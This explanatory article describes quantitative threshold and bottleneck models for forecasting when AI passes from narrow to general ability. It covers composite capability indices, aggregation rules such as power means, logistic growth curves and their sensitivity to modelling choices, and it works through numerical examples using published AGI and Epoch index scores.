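# Threshold and bottleneck models of the transition from narrow to general AI

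## What these models represent, and the ideas they use

Threshold and bottleneck models are quantitative models of how and when artificial intelligence might pass from narrow to general ability. Their builders score AI systems on several abilities, combine the scores into one number, project that number forward, and choose a threshold at which a system counts as general. The forecast is the date when the projection reaches that threshold. In many of these models, a single weak ability, the bottleneck, holds the combined number down, so the date depends mostly on how fast that ability improves.

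### Narrow and general AI

Moosavihaghighi's *Analyzing the Impacts of AI Development and Adaptation on Human Life* gives the textbook account, in which narrow AI performs specific tasks, such as recognising speech or playing a game. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is harder to define. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who wrote in 1997 of systems that rival the human brain and could be used in nearly any operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), gives a more recent definition that is easier to score against. It calls an AI general if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its abilities and its skill at each.

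The term "narrow" has also become hard to apply. A large language model can draft contracts, write code and translate poetry. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that calling such a system narrow because it "only does language" makes the idea of a single domain meaningless, while calling it general because it does many things erases the distinction between narrow and general. It proposes instead that a system is narrow if people have to adapt it, by re-prompting or retraining, whenever the setting changes in a way that matters. By that test, most of today's broad models are still narrow.

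Two categories may also be too few. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, Morris and colleagues sorted systems into narrow and general in 2023, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that generality comes in degrees and proposed five levels. A system at the highest level can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks in every domain.

Whether an existing system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of six families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. It was not supported by definitions that rank systems by depth and breadth, use human-style test profiles, or measure how efficiently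 a system learns new skills. The claim could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence about the replacement of human labour, and the sixth position does not allow yes-or-no verdicts. Aguilera Briones was the only scorer and used sources from 2024 and 2025, so someone else might well score one or two entries differently.

Much of the disagreement comes from choices that the definitions leave unstated. Aguilera Briones's example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", does not specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly objects that "human-level" intelligence has no standard set of tasks and no agreed way to combine abilities.

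A modeller who wants to forecast a date has to settle all of this, even if arbitrarily. The forecast requires a number with a measurable rate of change and distance from a threshold, because a yes-or-no property shows no trend to extrapolate before it changes. In these models, "narrow" and "general" therefore mean below and above a threshold that the modeller has chosen on a scale.

### The five parts of a model

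Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, called for models of this kind when hardly any existed. He criticized AI evaluation as static because researchers measured systems against benchmarks (standard tests) but had no account of how scores changed over time, or of how progress in a sub-field such as computer vision related to general intelligence. Forecasters mostly asked when "human-level AI" would arrive, which was a poor target because AI already far exceeded people in some areas. Brundage suggested a hierarchy with tasks at the bottom, abilities in the middle and general intelligence at the top. Later models vary a great deal, but five parts recur.

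These models start from **component scores**, with a separate score for each ability or input, such as memory, reasoning or research judgment. Burnell and colleagues list ten components, including perception, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. They expect a system that is seriously weak in any one of these to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. The components also have to be in the same system. Brundage gives the example of a customer service job that requires both perception and language. One program that sees well and another that talks well would not replace the worker.

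An **aggregation rule**, such as taking the average or the minimum, combines the component scores into a single number, the composite capability index. These two rules differ in compensability, or how far strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averages because a system can fail completely at memory and still have a respectable average. Hendrycks and colleagues, who average ten scores, concede that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia. When the index is the minimum, the weakest component is the limiting component, or bottleneck, and improving the others does not raise the index.

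Burnell and colleagues prefer to report a profile of ten scores without combining them. But one of their reference points is a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. Checking whether a system meets that standard applies the minimum rule with a threshold, because it does so exactly when the lowest of its ten percentile scores is above 50.

The **growth curve** describes how the index, or each component, changes with time. It may rise without limit, or it may approach but not pass a ceiling, also called a saturation level.

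The **threshold** is the value of a component or index at which the modeller counts a milestone as reached. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that thresholds are difficult to specify in advance and that people dispute their significance while events are unfolding.

Last comes the **crossing date**, the first time at which the modelled value reaches the threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, writes it formally. If x(t) is capability at time t and y is the threshold, then

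T(y) = inf{ t ≥ 0 : x(t) ≥ y }

which means the earliest time, counting from now, at which capability is at least y. If the curve levels off below y, no such time exists and the model has no crossing date at all. Burtsev puts present capability at 0, the effective limit of the current research paradigm at 1, AGI at 0.50 and superintelligence at 0.80. He calls these values illustrative, and nothing in his equations of growth singles out 0.50. Raise the line to 0.60 and AGI arrives later, although nothing about the AI has changed.

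Modellers also choose the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size. Scores can show roughly which of two systems is better, but not by how much, so a forecast can depend on the scale chosen. Suppose an index stands at 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years and the threshold is 80. A modeller who extends the doubling will forecast a crossing in one year, while one who extends the latest yearly gain of 20 points will forecast it in two. The doubling seems natural to extend on a logarithmic axis, where it is a straight line, but looks like explosive growth on an ordinary axis. If Lewis is right, a modeller cannot tell from the scores alone which axis shows capability accurately.

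### Stocks, flows, feedback and delay

Some growth curves are just lines fitted to past scores. Other models try to generate the curve from its causes, often using system dynamics, which represents a system as accumulated quantities, called stocks, and the rates at which they change, called flows. Dawes (2023), in *Computational modelling and sustainable development*, explains these terms with a heated room. The room's warmth is a stock, and the temperature is its level. The heat coming in from the heating and the heat escaping through the windows are flows. A flow changes a stock, and if the stock also changes the flow, there is a feedback loop.

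A thermostat creates a balancing loop, in which the net flow of heat into the room weakens as the room warms. If the target is 20 degrees and this flow closes half the remaining gap every ten minutes, a room at 10 degrees warms to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, getting closer to 20 without passing it.

With a delay added, the heating responds to the temperature of ten minutes ago. The room warms from 10 to 15 and then to 20, but the heating is still reacting to the reading of 15, so it drives the temperature up to 22.5. The room stays there for another ten minutes before it starts to cool. The target and the strength of the response are the same as before, so the delay alone causes the overshoot.

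In a reinforcing loop, by contrast, growth causes more growth. A larger population, for example, has more births and so grows further. Moosavihaghighi describes a similar loop for AI, in which better AI raises productivity, higher productivity raises economic growth, and growth pays for more investment in AI. Delays matter here too, and Burtsev's equations include one between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results.

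Jay Forrester developed system dynamics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s and 1960s. It became famous through *The Limits to Growth*, a study from the early 1970s for the Club of Rome. In the study's model, population and the economy reinforce their own growth, while pollution and the loss of resources restrain them only later, so the simulated world can overshoot and collapse. According to Dawes, critics replied that the model depended on a great many parameters and assumed relationships for which nobody could reconstruct the data. Newer system dynamics models raise the same question of whether data support their parameters and assumptions. One example is *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI*, a 2026 project that connects AI capability, public harm and regulation through parameters that the user sets.

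### The logistic curve

Put a reinforcing loop and a balancing loop together, without delay, and the simplest result is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that many of these models use for growth under a ceiling:

x(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here x(t) is the score at time t, exp is the exponential function, and L is the score's ceiling. The midpoint m is the time when the score reaches half of L and is rising fastest. The growth rate k sets how steep the curve is, so a larger k makes the rise happen in a shorter period.

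With a ceiling of 100, a growth rate of 1 per year and a midpoint in year 5, the score is about 5 in year 2, 12 in year 3, 27 in year 4 and 50 in year 5. After that it climbs to 73, 88 and 95. The two loops are easier to see in the equation for the rate of change,

dx/dt = k · x · (1 − x/L)

When x is small, the bracketed term is close to 1 and the score grows in proportion to its own size, which is the reinforcing loop. As x approaches the ceiling L, the bracketed term shrinks towards zero and growth slows towards zero with it. The score never reaches L, so the model can give a date for crossing a threshold only if the threshold is below L.

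In its early years, the S-curve is nearly indistinguishable from an exponential one. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, gives this as a reason for caution in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because when all the data come from the left side of the S, small differences in them can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

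L can also stand for either the maximum score on a test, 100%, or a claimed limit on how capable AI can become. Lewis notes that scores slow down as they near 100% because there is no room left above them, which doesn't prove that AI progress is slowing. The ceiling also doesn't have to be fixed. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), for instance, it depends on the state of the system, through a composite of AI test scores.

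Some measures, such as the time horizon, have no built-in upper limit. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, introduced it. It describes the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software, rather than how long the AI spends working. To calculate it, METR fits a logistic curve to the chance of success, with task length rather than calendar time on the horizontal axis. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. Although the success rate cannot exceed 100%, the horizon can keep growing as long as there are longer tasks to set.

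### A toy model with two components

Suppose a system has two components, reasoning and long-term memory, each with a maximum score of 100, and a modeller sets the threshold for general AI at 90. Reasoning is at 98 and has almost stopped rising, while memory is at 74 and gains two points a year.

The average of the two scores is 86, which looks close to the general AI threshold of 90, but the minimum is memory's score of 74. If reasoning stays where it is, the average reaches 90 in four years, when memory is still at 82. The minimum takes eight years, because memory itself has to reach 90. Raising reasoning to 100 tomorrow would bring the average to 90 a year sooner, but the minimum would still take eight years.

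## Building a composite capability index

The two-component example assumed scores of 98 for reasoning and 74 for memory. In practice, a modeller has to choose the components, measure each one, convert the measurements to a common scale (normalise them), decide how much each should count, and combine them.

Suppose a system solves 45 of 60 reasoning problems and remembers 12 of 40 facts from the day before. It scores 75% and 30% of the maximum possible, for an average of 52.5%. Relative to a typical adult, who solves 50 of the problems and remembers 20 of the facts, it scores 90% and 60%, for an average of 75%. If the modeller gives reasoning twice the weight of memory, the same results produce averages of 60% and 80%.

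Researchers also differ on which components to include. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out metacognition, which Burnell and colleagues include, and spread social skill across knowledge, reasoning and vision instead of scoring it separately.

### Ten human abilities on a scale of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues took their components from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built this theory from about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. The theory puts general ability at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and many narrow skills at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, so the researchers had many human tests to adapt.

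Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, divided among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation, for a total of 7 out of 10.

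| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
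| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** |

GPT-5's total sometimes appears as 58%, but the paper's ten scores add up to 57%. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models.

The zeros for memory storage come from tests such as recalling a grocery list from earlier in the day or the ending of a draft novel from the day before. Retrieval is a separate ability, because a model can know a lot from training and still be unable to store anything new. Both models scored 0 of the 4 retrieval points for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

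A total score of 100% counts as AGI. The stated standard is a well-educated adult, but Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested. That is more than a college degree requires, so many graduates would presumably fall short. A model also gets no credit for exceeding the standard. GPT-5 already scores 10 out of 10 in mathematics, so a later model that proved new theorems would get the same score.

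People grade by hand, using task descriptions and sample questions. This lets them switch to better tests as they appear, and makes it harder for a developer to raise the score by training on known questions. It also means two graders can reach different totals. A disagreement over induction alone could move the result by a few points.

Only two models have been scored, so any trend is a line through two points. The total rose by about 12.5 points a year between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At that rate it would reach 100 in January 2029. This date looks doubtful because 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacks are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where it gained nothing over GPT-4. If those three scores stayed the same and the other seven abilities all reached 10, the total would be 77.

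### Unequal weights and repeated tests

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage gets 9 points from the pair, the same as a system with those two scores reversed. Reynolds thinks the two failures are very different, because a slow system can still learn and reason, while one that retains nothing can't build on experience.

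He proposes to weight each ability by how central it is to intelligence:

wᵢ = λ · gᵢ + (1 − λ) · sᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of ability i. The term gᵢ is based on the ability's g-loading, a measure of how closely people's scores on it track their general ability. The term sᵢ is a judgment about how much other abilities depend on it. Each set of values sums to 1 across the ten abilities. Reynolds would vary λ between 0.6 and 0.9, so that the human data always outweigh the judgment, and report the resulting range of scores.

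His illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed. Applying these weights to the table above raises GPT-4 from 27% to about 30% and GPT-5 from 57% to about 64%. Changing only the weights therefore moves the date when a straight line through the totals reaches 100% from January 2029 to February 2028.

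These weights worsen the very problem Reynolds complains about. Memory storage now counts for 7% instead of 10%, so a system with no storage and full marks elsewhere would score 93%, up from 90%. The g-loadings come from people, nearly all of whom can form new memories. They show how differences in memory correlate with differences in general ability, which tells us little about a mind that can't form new memories. Reynolds acknowledges that the loadings are correlations, and would replace them with experiments that weaken one ability in an AI system and measure the damage to the others. But as long as the index is a weighted sum, storage would need a very large weight for a system without it to score low.

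Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once. Suppose a model scores 70% on reasoning, then 30% on similar problems in a fresh session a day later. Evaluators would usually report the 70%. Reynolds would repeat the tests after one day, three days and a week, reword the questions, and remove aids such as search tools or a long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

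He also proposes a separate measure of durable learning. A tester teaches the system something, checks it immediately, and tests it again without aids after each delay. The tester then divides each later score by the first and averages the results. A system that scores 80% at first and then 60%, 40% and 20% has kept three-quarters, half and a quarter of what it learned, so its durable-learning score is 0.5.

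The aids can hide a weakness. In one of Reynolds's hypothetical cases, two systems both score 80% on retrieval with all their aids. Without them, one falls to 65% and the other to 20%. A forecaster who starts both from 80% will put the second much too close to the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues have a similar worry about models that use a huge context window in place of long-term memory, which they call a "capability contortion." They already test storage by asking about earlier days, so Reynolds's main addition is to retest the other nine abilities. Because his numbers are hypothetical, they can't be used to estimate how far GPT-5's 57% would fall without aids.

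### Inferring ability and difficulty together

The Epoch Capabilities Index starts from benchmark results instead of a theory of the mind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes it using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The difficulty they faced was that few models take the same tests. Averaging whatever scores exist would favour models that happened to take easy ones. Their method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark at the same time, much as chess sites give ratings to puzzles as well as to players. The formula is

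score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Its horizontal axis is capability, whereas growth models use time. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above. With a steeper slope, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrower range of capability.

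This method can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy test and a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. A third model takes both tests and scores 95% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. It must then be about three units above the easy test and two below the hard one, so the hard test is five units above the easy one. The old model is one unit above the easy test and the new model is level with the hard test, so the new model is four units ahead of the old one.

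Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores, leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150.

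The choice of benchmarks has much the same effect as weighting them by hand, which nobody does for this index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. They also think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Abilities that no benchmark tests don't affect the index, so a lack of long-term memory lowers a system's score only if some benchmark requires it.

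The formula also assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this linear picture because AI can be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. The benchmark data show signs of this. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Even so, for benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula explained 71% of the variation in scores on average. One number seems to summarise the existing benchmarks fairly well, but this is weaker evidence about abilities they leave out.

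### The trend and the newest scores

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year among reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and first came out in September 2024. Among non-reasoning models, including all earlier ones, the rate was about 6 points a year. As of 1 September 2026, the highest score in Epoch's data was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June. Extending the reasoning-model trend to early December 2026 gives a score of about 169, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175 for the next record-setting model.

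Because the pace changed, anyone forecasting from the older trend would have been badly wrong. The trend line for non-reasoning models doesn't reach 162.5 until spring 2029, almost three years after Claude Fable 5 did.

The data may not firmly establish such a break. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for a change by date instead of by type of model, and found that progress had nearly doubled in speed from April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Ho and colleagues also tested their detection method on simulated histories with no acceleration, and on average it reported one 38% of the time. The case for a real speed-up is stronger than that figure suggests, because METR's time horizons also accelerated in 2024, but the speed-up's exact date and cause are less certain.

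The individual scores have wide margins too. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which spans more than five months of progress at the recent rate. Since Epoch AI fits all the models together, a new result for one can change the others' scores. Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 in an earlier table and 153.1 in a later one.

Changes to the tests affect other indices similarly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, corrected answer keys and changed its grading when it revised its Intelligence Index in September. It ranked Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in its note on the revision, but had the two models tied at 53 in a note dated five days later. A difference of a point or two on such indices is weak evidence that one model is better.

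### How a test fills up while capability rises

Most individual benchmarks saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. The formula above shows how this happens even when capability grows at a constant rate. In the table below, capability rises by one unit a year. Both tests have a slope of 1, with a difficulty of 0 for the easy test and 5 for the hard one.

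| Year | Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 12% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 27% |
| 5 | 5 | 99% | 50% |

Capability rises by the same amount each year, but scores on the easy test rise by 23 points, then 15, 7, 3 and 1, which could suggest that AI is reaching a limit. The hard test alone would show almost no progress for two years and then a sudden surge. The combined index avoids both distortions by relying on whichever test is in its steep, informative range at the time.

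Scores on real tests can also level off below 100% if some answers in the key are wrong, and on a multiple-choice test with four options they start at about 25%, the score for guessing. Ho and colleagues expect their method to overestimate the difficulty of a new benchmark when nearly every model scores close to zero on it.

An index without a maximum still needs harder tests as models improve. If a model scored 100% on every benchmark, we could conclude from the formula that it was far above the hardest one, but not how far. Epoch AI guards against this in its indices for single domains, such as mathematics, by requiring a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain.

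Lewis's objection that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size also applies to the open-ended scale. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. These steps count as equal because the index uses a logistic curve, in which each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. A modeller could stretch the upper part of the scale, change the shape of the curves to match, and predict the same benchmark scores, but the straight line of 14 points a year would then bend upwards.

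### Forecasting with and without a finish line

The index of Hendrycks and colleagues defines general AI as a score of 100. A forecaster only has to estimate when the total will reach 100, and anyone who accepts the definition can later check whether it did. However, the index slows down as abilities reach full marks, even if the AI keeps improving at them. Reading, writing and mathematics contributed 10 of the 30 points gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they are now at full marks, so all further gains must come from the abilities that are behind.

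The Epoch index can keep rising, which makes it better for measuring the pace of progress over many years, but no value on it means "general". If the present trend holds, the index will pass 180 in September 2027 and 200 in February 2029. A forecaster could set the threshold for AGI at either value, and the benchmark data would give no reason to prefer one. Choosing a threshold requires something beyond those data, such as a judgment about what a system at that level could do, or a conversion to another measure like the time horizon.

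GPT-4 and GPT-5 have scores on both scales, which allows a tentative conversion of the AGI threshold to the Epoch index. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the Epoch index rose by about 24 points and the AGI score by 30. If that ratio held, the remaining 43 points on the AGI scale would correspond to another 34 on the Epoch index, putting AGI at about 184. On its current trend, the Epoch index would reach that level around the end of 2027, a year earlier than the date projected by a straight line through the two AGI scores.

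Neither date deserves much confidence. The conversion assumes that memory storage, retrieval and speed will improve as benchmark results do, but none of these improved between the two models, even though benchmark results did. Aguilera Briones makes the related point that three leading definitions of AGI, including this one, measure different quantities and so can't serve as rival estimates of the same thing.

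## How a weak component enters the index

GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage. This lowers its overall score by only 10 points out of 100 in the index of Hendrycks and colleagues, but under the minimum rule it would reduce the overall score to zero. A modeller can choose from a continuous range of rules between these two by setting a single number.

### From the average to the minimum

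Fourati uses a family of formulas called power means, or generalized means:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the component scores, n is the number of components, and the exponent p sets the compensability. The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

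Suppose a system scores 80 on reasoning and 20 on memory.

| p | Rule | Index | Elasticity of substitution | Reasoning points that match one memory point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 50 | Infinite | 1 |
| 0.5 | Between average and geometric mean | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 40 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 32 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 20 | 0 | No number is enough |

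The last column compares small improvements. A small gain in a component raises the index in proportion to that component's score to the power p − 1, so one more point of memory raises it as much as (80/20)^(1 − p) more points of reasoning. At p = 1, a point of either has the same effect. At p = −1, adding one point of memory raises the index more than adding ten points of reasoning.

Economists call this formula the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. The components are inputs, such as labour and machines, and the index is output. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − p). With an elasticity of 2, a 1% rise in the cost of labour relative to machines leads a cost-minimising firm to use about 2% more machines per worker. With an elasticity of 0.5, the firm uses only about 0.5% more, because machines are a poor replacement for workers. Some models of AI research and production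 also use this function.

A bottleneck is therefore a matter of degree. In the example, memory holds the index back a little at p = 0.5, a lot at p = −1, and completely only in the limit. But there is a threshold at p = 0, where the elasticity is 1. A system with a zero on one of ten components and full marks on the rest scores 90% at p = 1 and 81% at p = 0.5, but zero when p is 0 or lower.

The choice of rule affects a forecast more when the scores are more uneven. In the earlier two-component example, the average reached the threshold in 4 years and the minimum in 8. The geometric mean takes 4.3 years, the harmonic mean takes 4.6, and even p = −10 takes only 6. With scores this close together, most rules in the family give almost the same date. GPT-5's scores run from 0 to 100, so the choice matters much more there.

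### The number that replaces GPT-5's zero

Fourati applies the power means to the ten ability scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5 scores 58% at p = 1, 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and 0% at p = −1. GPT-4 scores 27% at p = 1 and 0% at p = 0. To avoid relying on a single exponent, Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He calls this average a measure of coherence, meaning adequate ability in every area instead of high ability in only a few.

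The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth, which he describes as a safeguard against numerical collapse and as a possible "minimal detectable competence." The result depends heavily on the value chosen for this floor.

GPT-5's nine other scores in the earlier table, as fractions of full marks, multiply to about 0.00726. Multiplying this by a floor of 0.000001 gives 0.00000000726, whose tenth root is 0.153, or 15%. Fourati's 58% and 16% both fit a working-memory score of 0.5, but Hendrycks and colleagues give 0.4, as do the sub-scores in Fourati's own appendix.

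With a floor of one thousandth instead, the tenth root is 0.306, and with one hundredth it is 0.386.

| Floor, as a share of full marks | GPT-4, geometric mean | GPT-5, geometric mean | GPT-5, averaged over p from −1 to 1 | Year a straight line through the two geometric means reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 0.2% | 15% | 23% | 2039 |
| One thousandth | 4% | 31% | 28% | 2031 |
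| One hundredth | 9% | 39% | 36% | 2030 |

The two models are the same in every row, but changing the floor, which Fourati introduced for numerical stability, moves the forecast date by more than eight years. A line through two points is a poor forecast whatever the floor. Because GPT-4 has four zeros, a lower floor reduces its geometric mean more than GPT-5's and makes the progress between them look larger. GPT-5's geometric mean is 66 times GPT-4's with the lowest floor and about four times with the highest.

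The index even depends on the scale used for the floor. Fourati's formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and on that scale a floor of one millionth would give GPT-5 about 10%. The same floor gives the published 16% only if scores run from 0 to 1.

If the floor represents the smallest ability a test can detect, one millionth is far too low. A test with 100 questions cannot distinguish a system that would answer one question in a thousand correctly from one that would answer none. One hundredth is a more natural choice, and with that floor GPT-5's geometric mean is about 39% rather than 16%.

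Averaging over p doesn't remove the problem, because the range is another choice. Fourati stops at −1 because below that the result depends almost entirely on the weakest score. With his floor, GPT-5 scores practically nothing once p is much below zero, so extending the range downwards mostly adds near-zero values to the average. GPT-5's average is about 45% for p from 0 to 1 and 23% from −1 to 1, and it would be 12% from −3 to 1.

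Strict rules are also sensitive to very low scores that are not zero. In an appendix, Fourati applies the same method to published results on 17 benchmarks, where Gemini 3 Pro scores highest, at 67%. Its plain average is 72% and its harmonic mean is 61%, so the rule makes little difference when scores are fairly even. But it reverses the ranking of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 averages 58% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 57%, while their harmonic means are 11% and 17%.

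Most of that reversal comes from a set of very hard mathematics contest problems, on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.6%. This 0.6-point gap affects the harmonic mean more than Claude's 33-point lead on a test of reading computer screens (36.2% to 3.5%), because the harmonic mean averages reciprocals, and 1/1.0 and 1/1.6 are further apart than 1/3.5 and 1/36.2. It seems hard to defend a measure of general ability that gives the smaller gap more weight.

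The rule can also apply inside each component. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning includes a zero for adaptation, and Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of the reasoning skills would reduce it to 19%. He concludes that even his overall 24% is optimistic. The 19% again depends on the floor, and would be 38% with a floor of one thousandth.

### Adding a little memory

Fourati also simulates a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from 0 to 30% while its other nine scores stay the same. He reports that the index rises substantially at every value of p. With the domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, the arithmetic mean rises from 57% to 60%, the geometric mean from 15% to 54%, and the harmonic mean from zero to 49%. The average over p rises from 23% to 54%. With no zero scores left, the floor no longer affects the index, and the results of the different rules are much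 closer together.

Most of this gain comes from the first percentage point of storage, which lifts the geometric mean from 15% to 39%. The next 29 points lift it only to 54%. A system that could recall one fact in a hundred from yesterday would be nearly as forgetful as before, but a forecaster who plotted this index over time would see a leap in general ability when memory had barely improved.

### Do benchmark scores support the stricter measure?

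Fourati supports the average over p with results from two hard benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, in which a system works out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. He considers these scores much closer to GPT-5's 24% on his measure than to its ordinary average of 58%. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, he puts GPT-4 at about 6%, close to its 7% on his measure and well below its ordinary average of 27%.

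This is weak support because a benchmark percentage depends on how hard the designers made the questions, so a match with a percentage on another scale may be a coincidence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 54.2% on the second. A comparison with the first version would have favoured a much more lenient rule. The human reference points also differ, since an average person scores about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, whereas 100% on the ability index represents a well-educated adult.

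The two scores are also low for different reasons. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning and doesn't require a system to remember anything from the day before, whereas GPT-5's score on Fourati's measure is low mainly because of its zero for storage. BIG-Bench Extra Hard has a further problem as independent evidence. Its headline scores are harmonic means across its tasks, so a low score partly reflects the same kind of strict averaging rule that Fourati is trying to justify.

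Later ARC-AGI-2 scores no longer matched Fourati's measure. Vahdati and colleagues report that by February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 68.8% and Gemini 3 Deep Think 84.6%. With Fourati's floor, a system with no memory storage can score at most about 38% on his measure, even with full marks for everything else. Unless these newer systems had also gained long-term storage, their benchmark scores were far above the highest score his measure could give them.

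A resemblance between two pairs of numbers isn't enough to determine how far strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, but this doesn't show that the average is the better rule.

### Gates

A modeller can also give every component its own threshold, or gate, and require a system to pass all of them. A component just below its gate fails the whole system, and a score far above its gate earns nothing extra. This works like the minimum rule after dividing each score by its own threshold. If T₁ to Tₙ are the dates on which the components pass their gates, and none later falls back, the crossing date is the latest of them:

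T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

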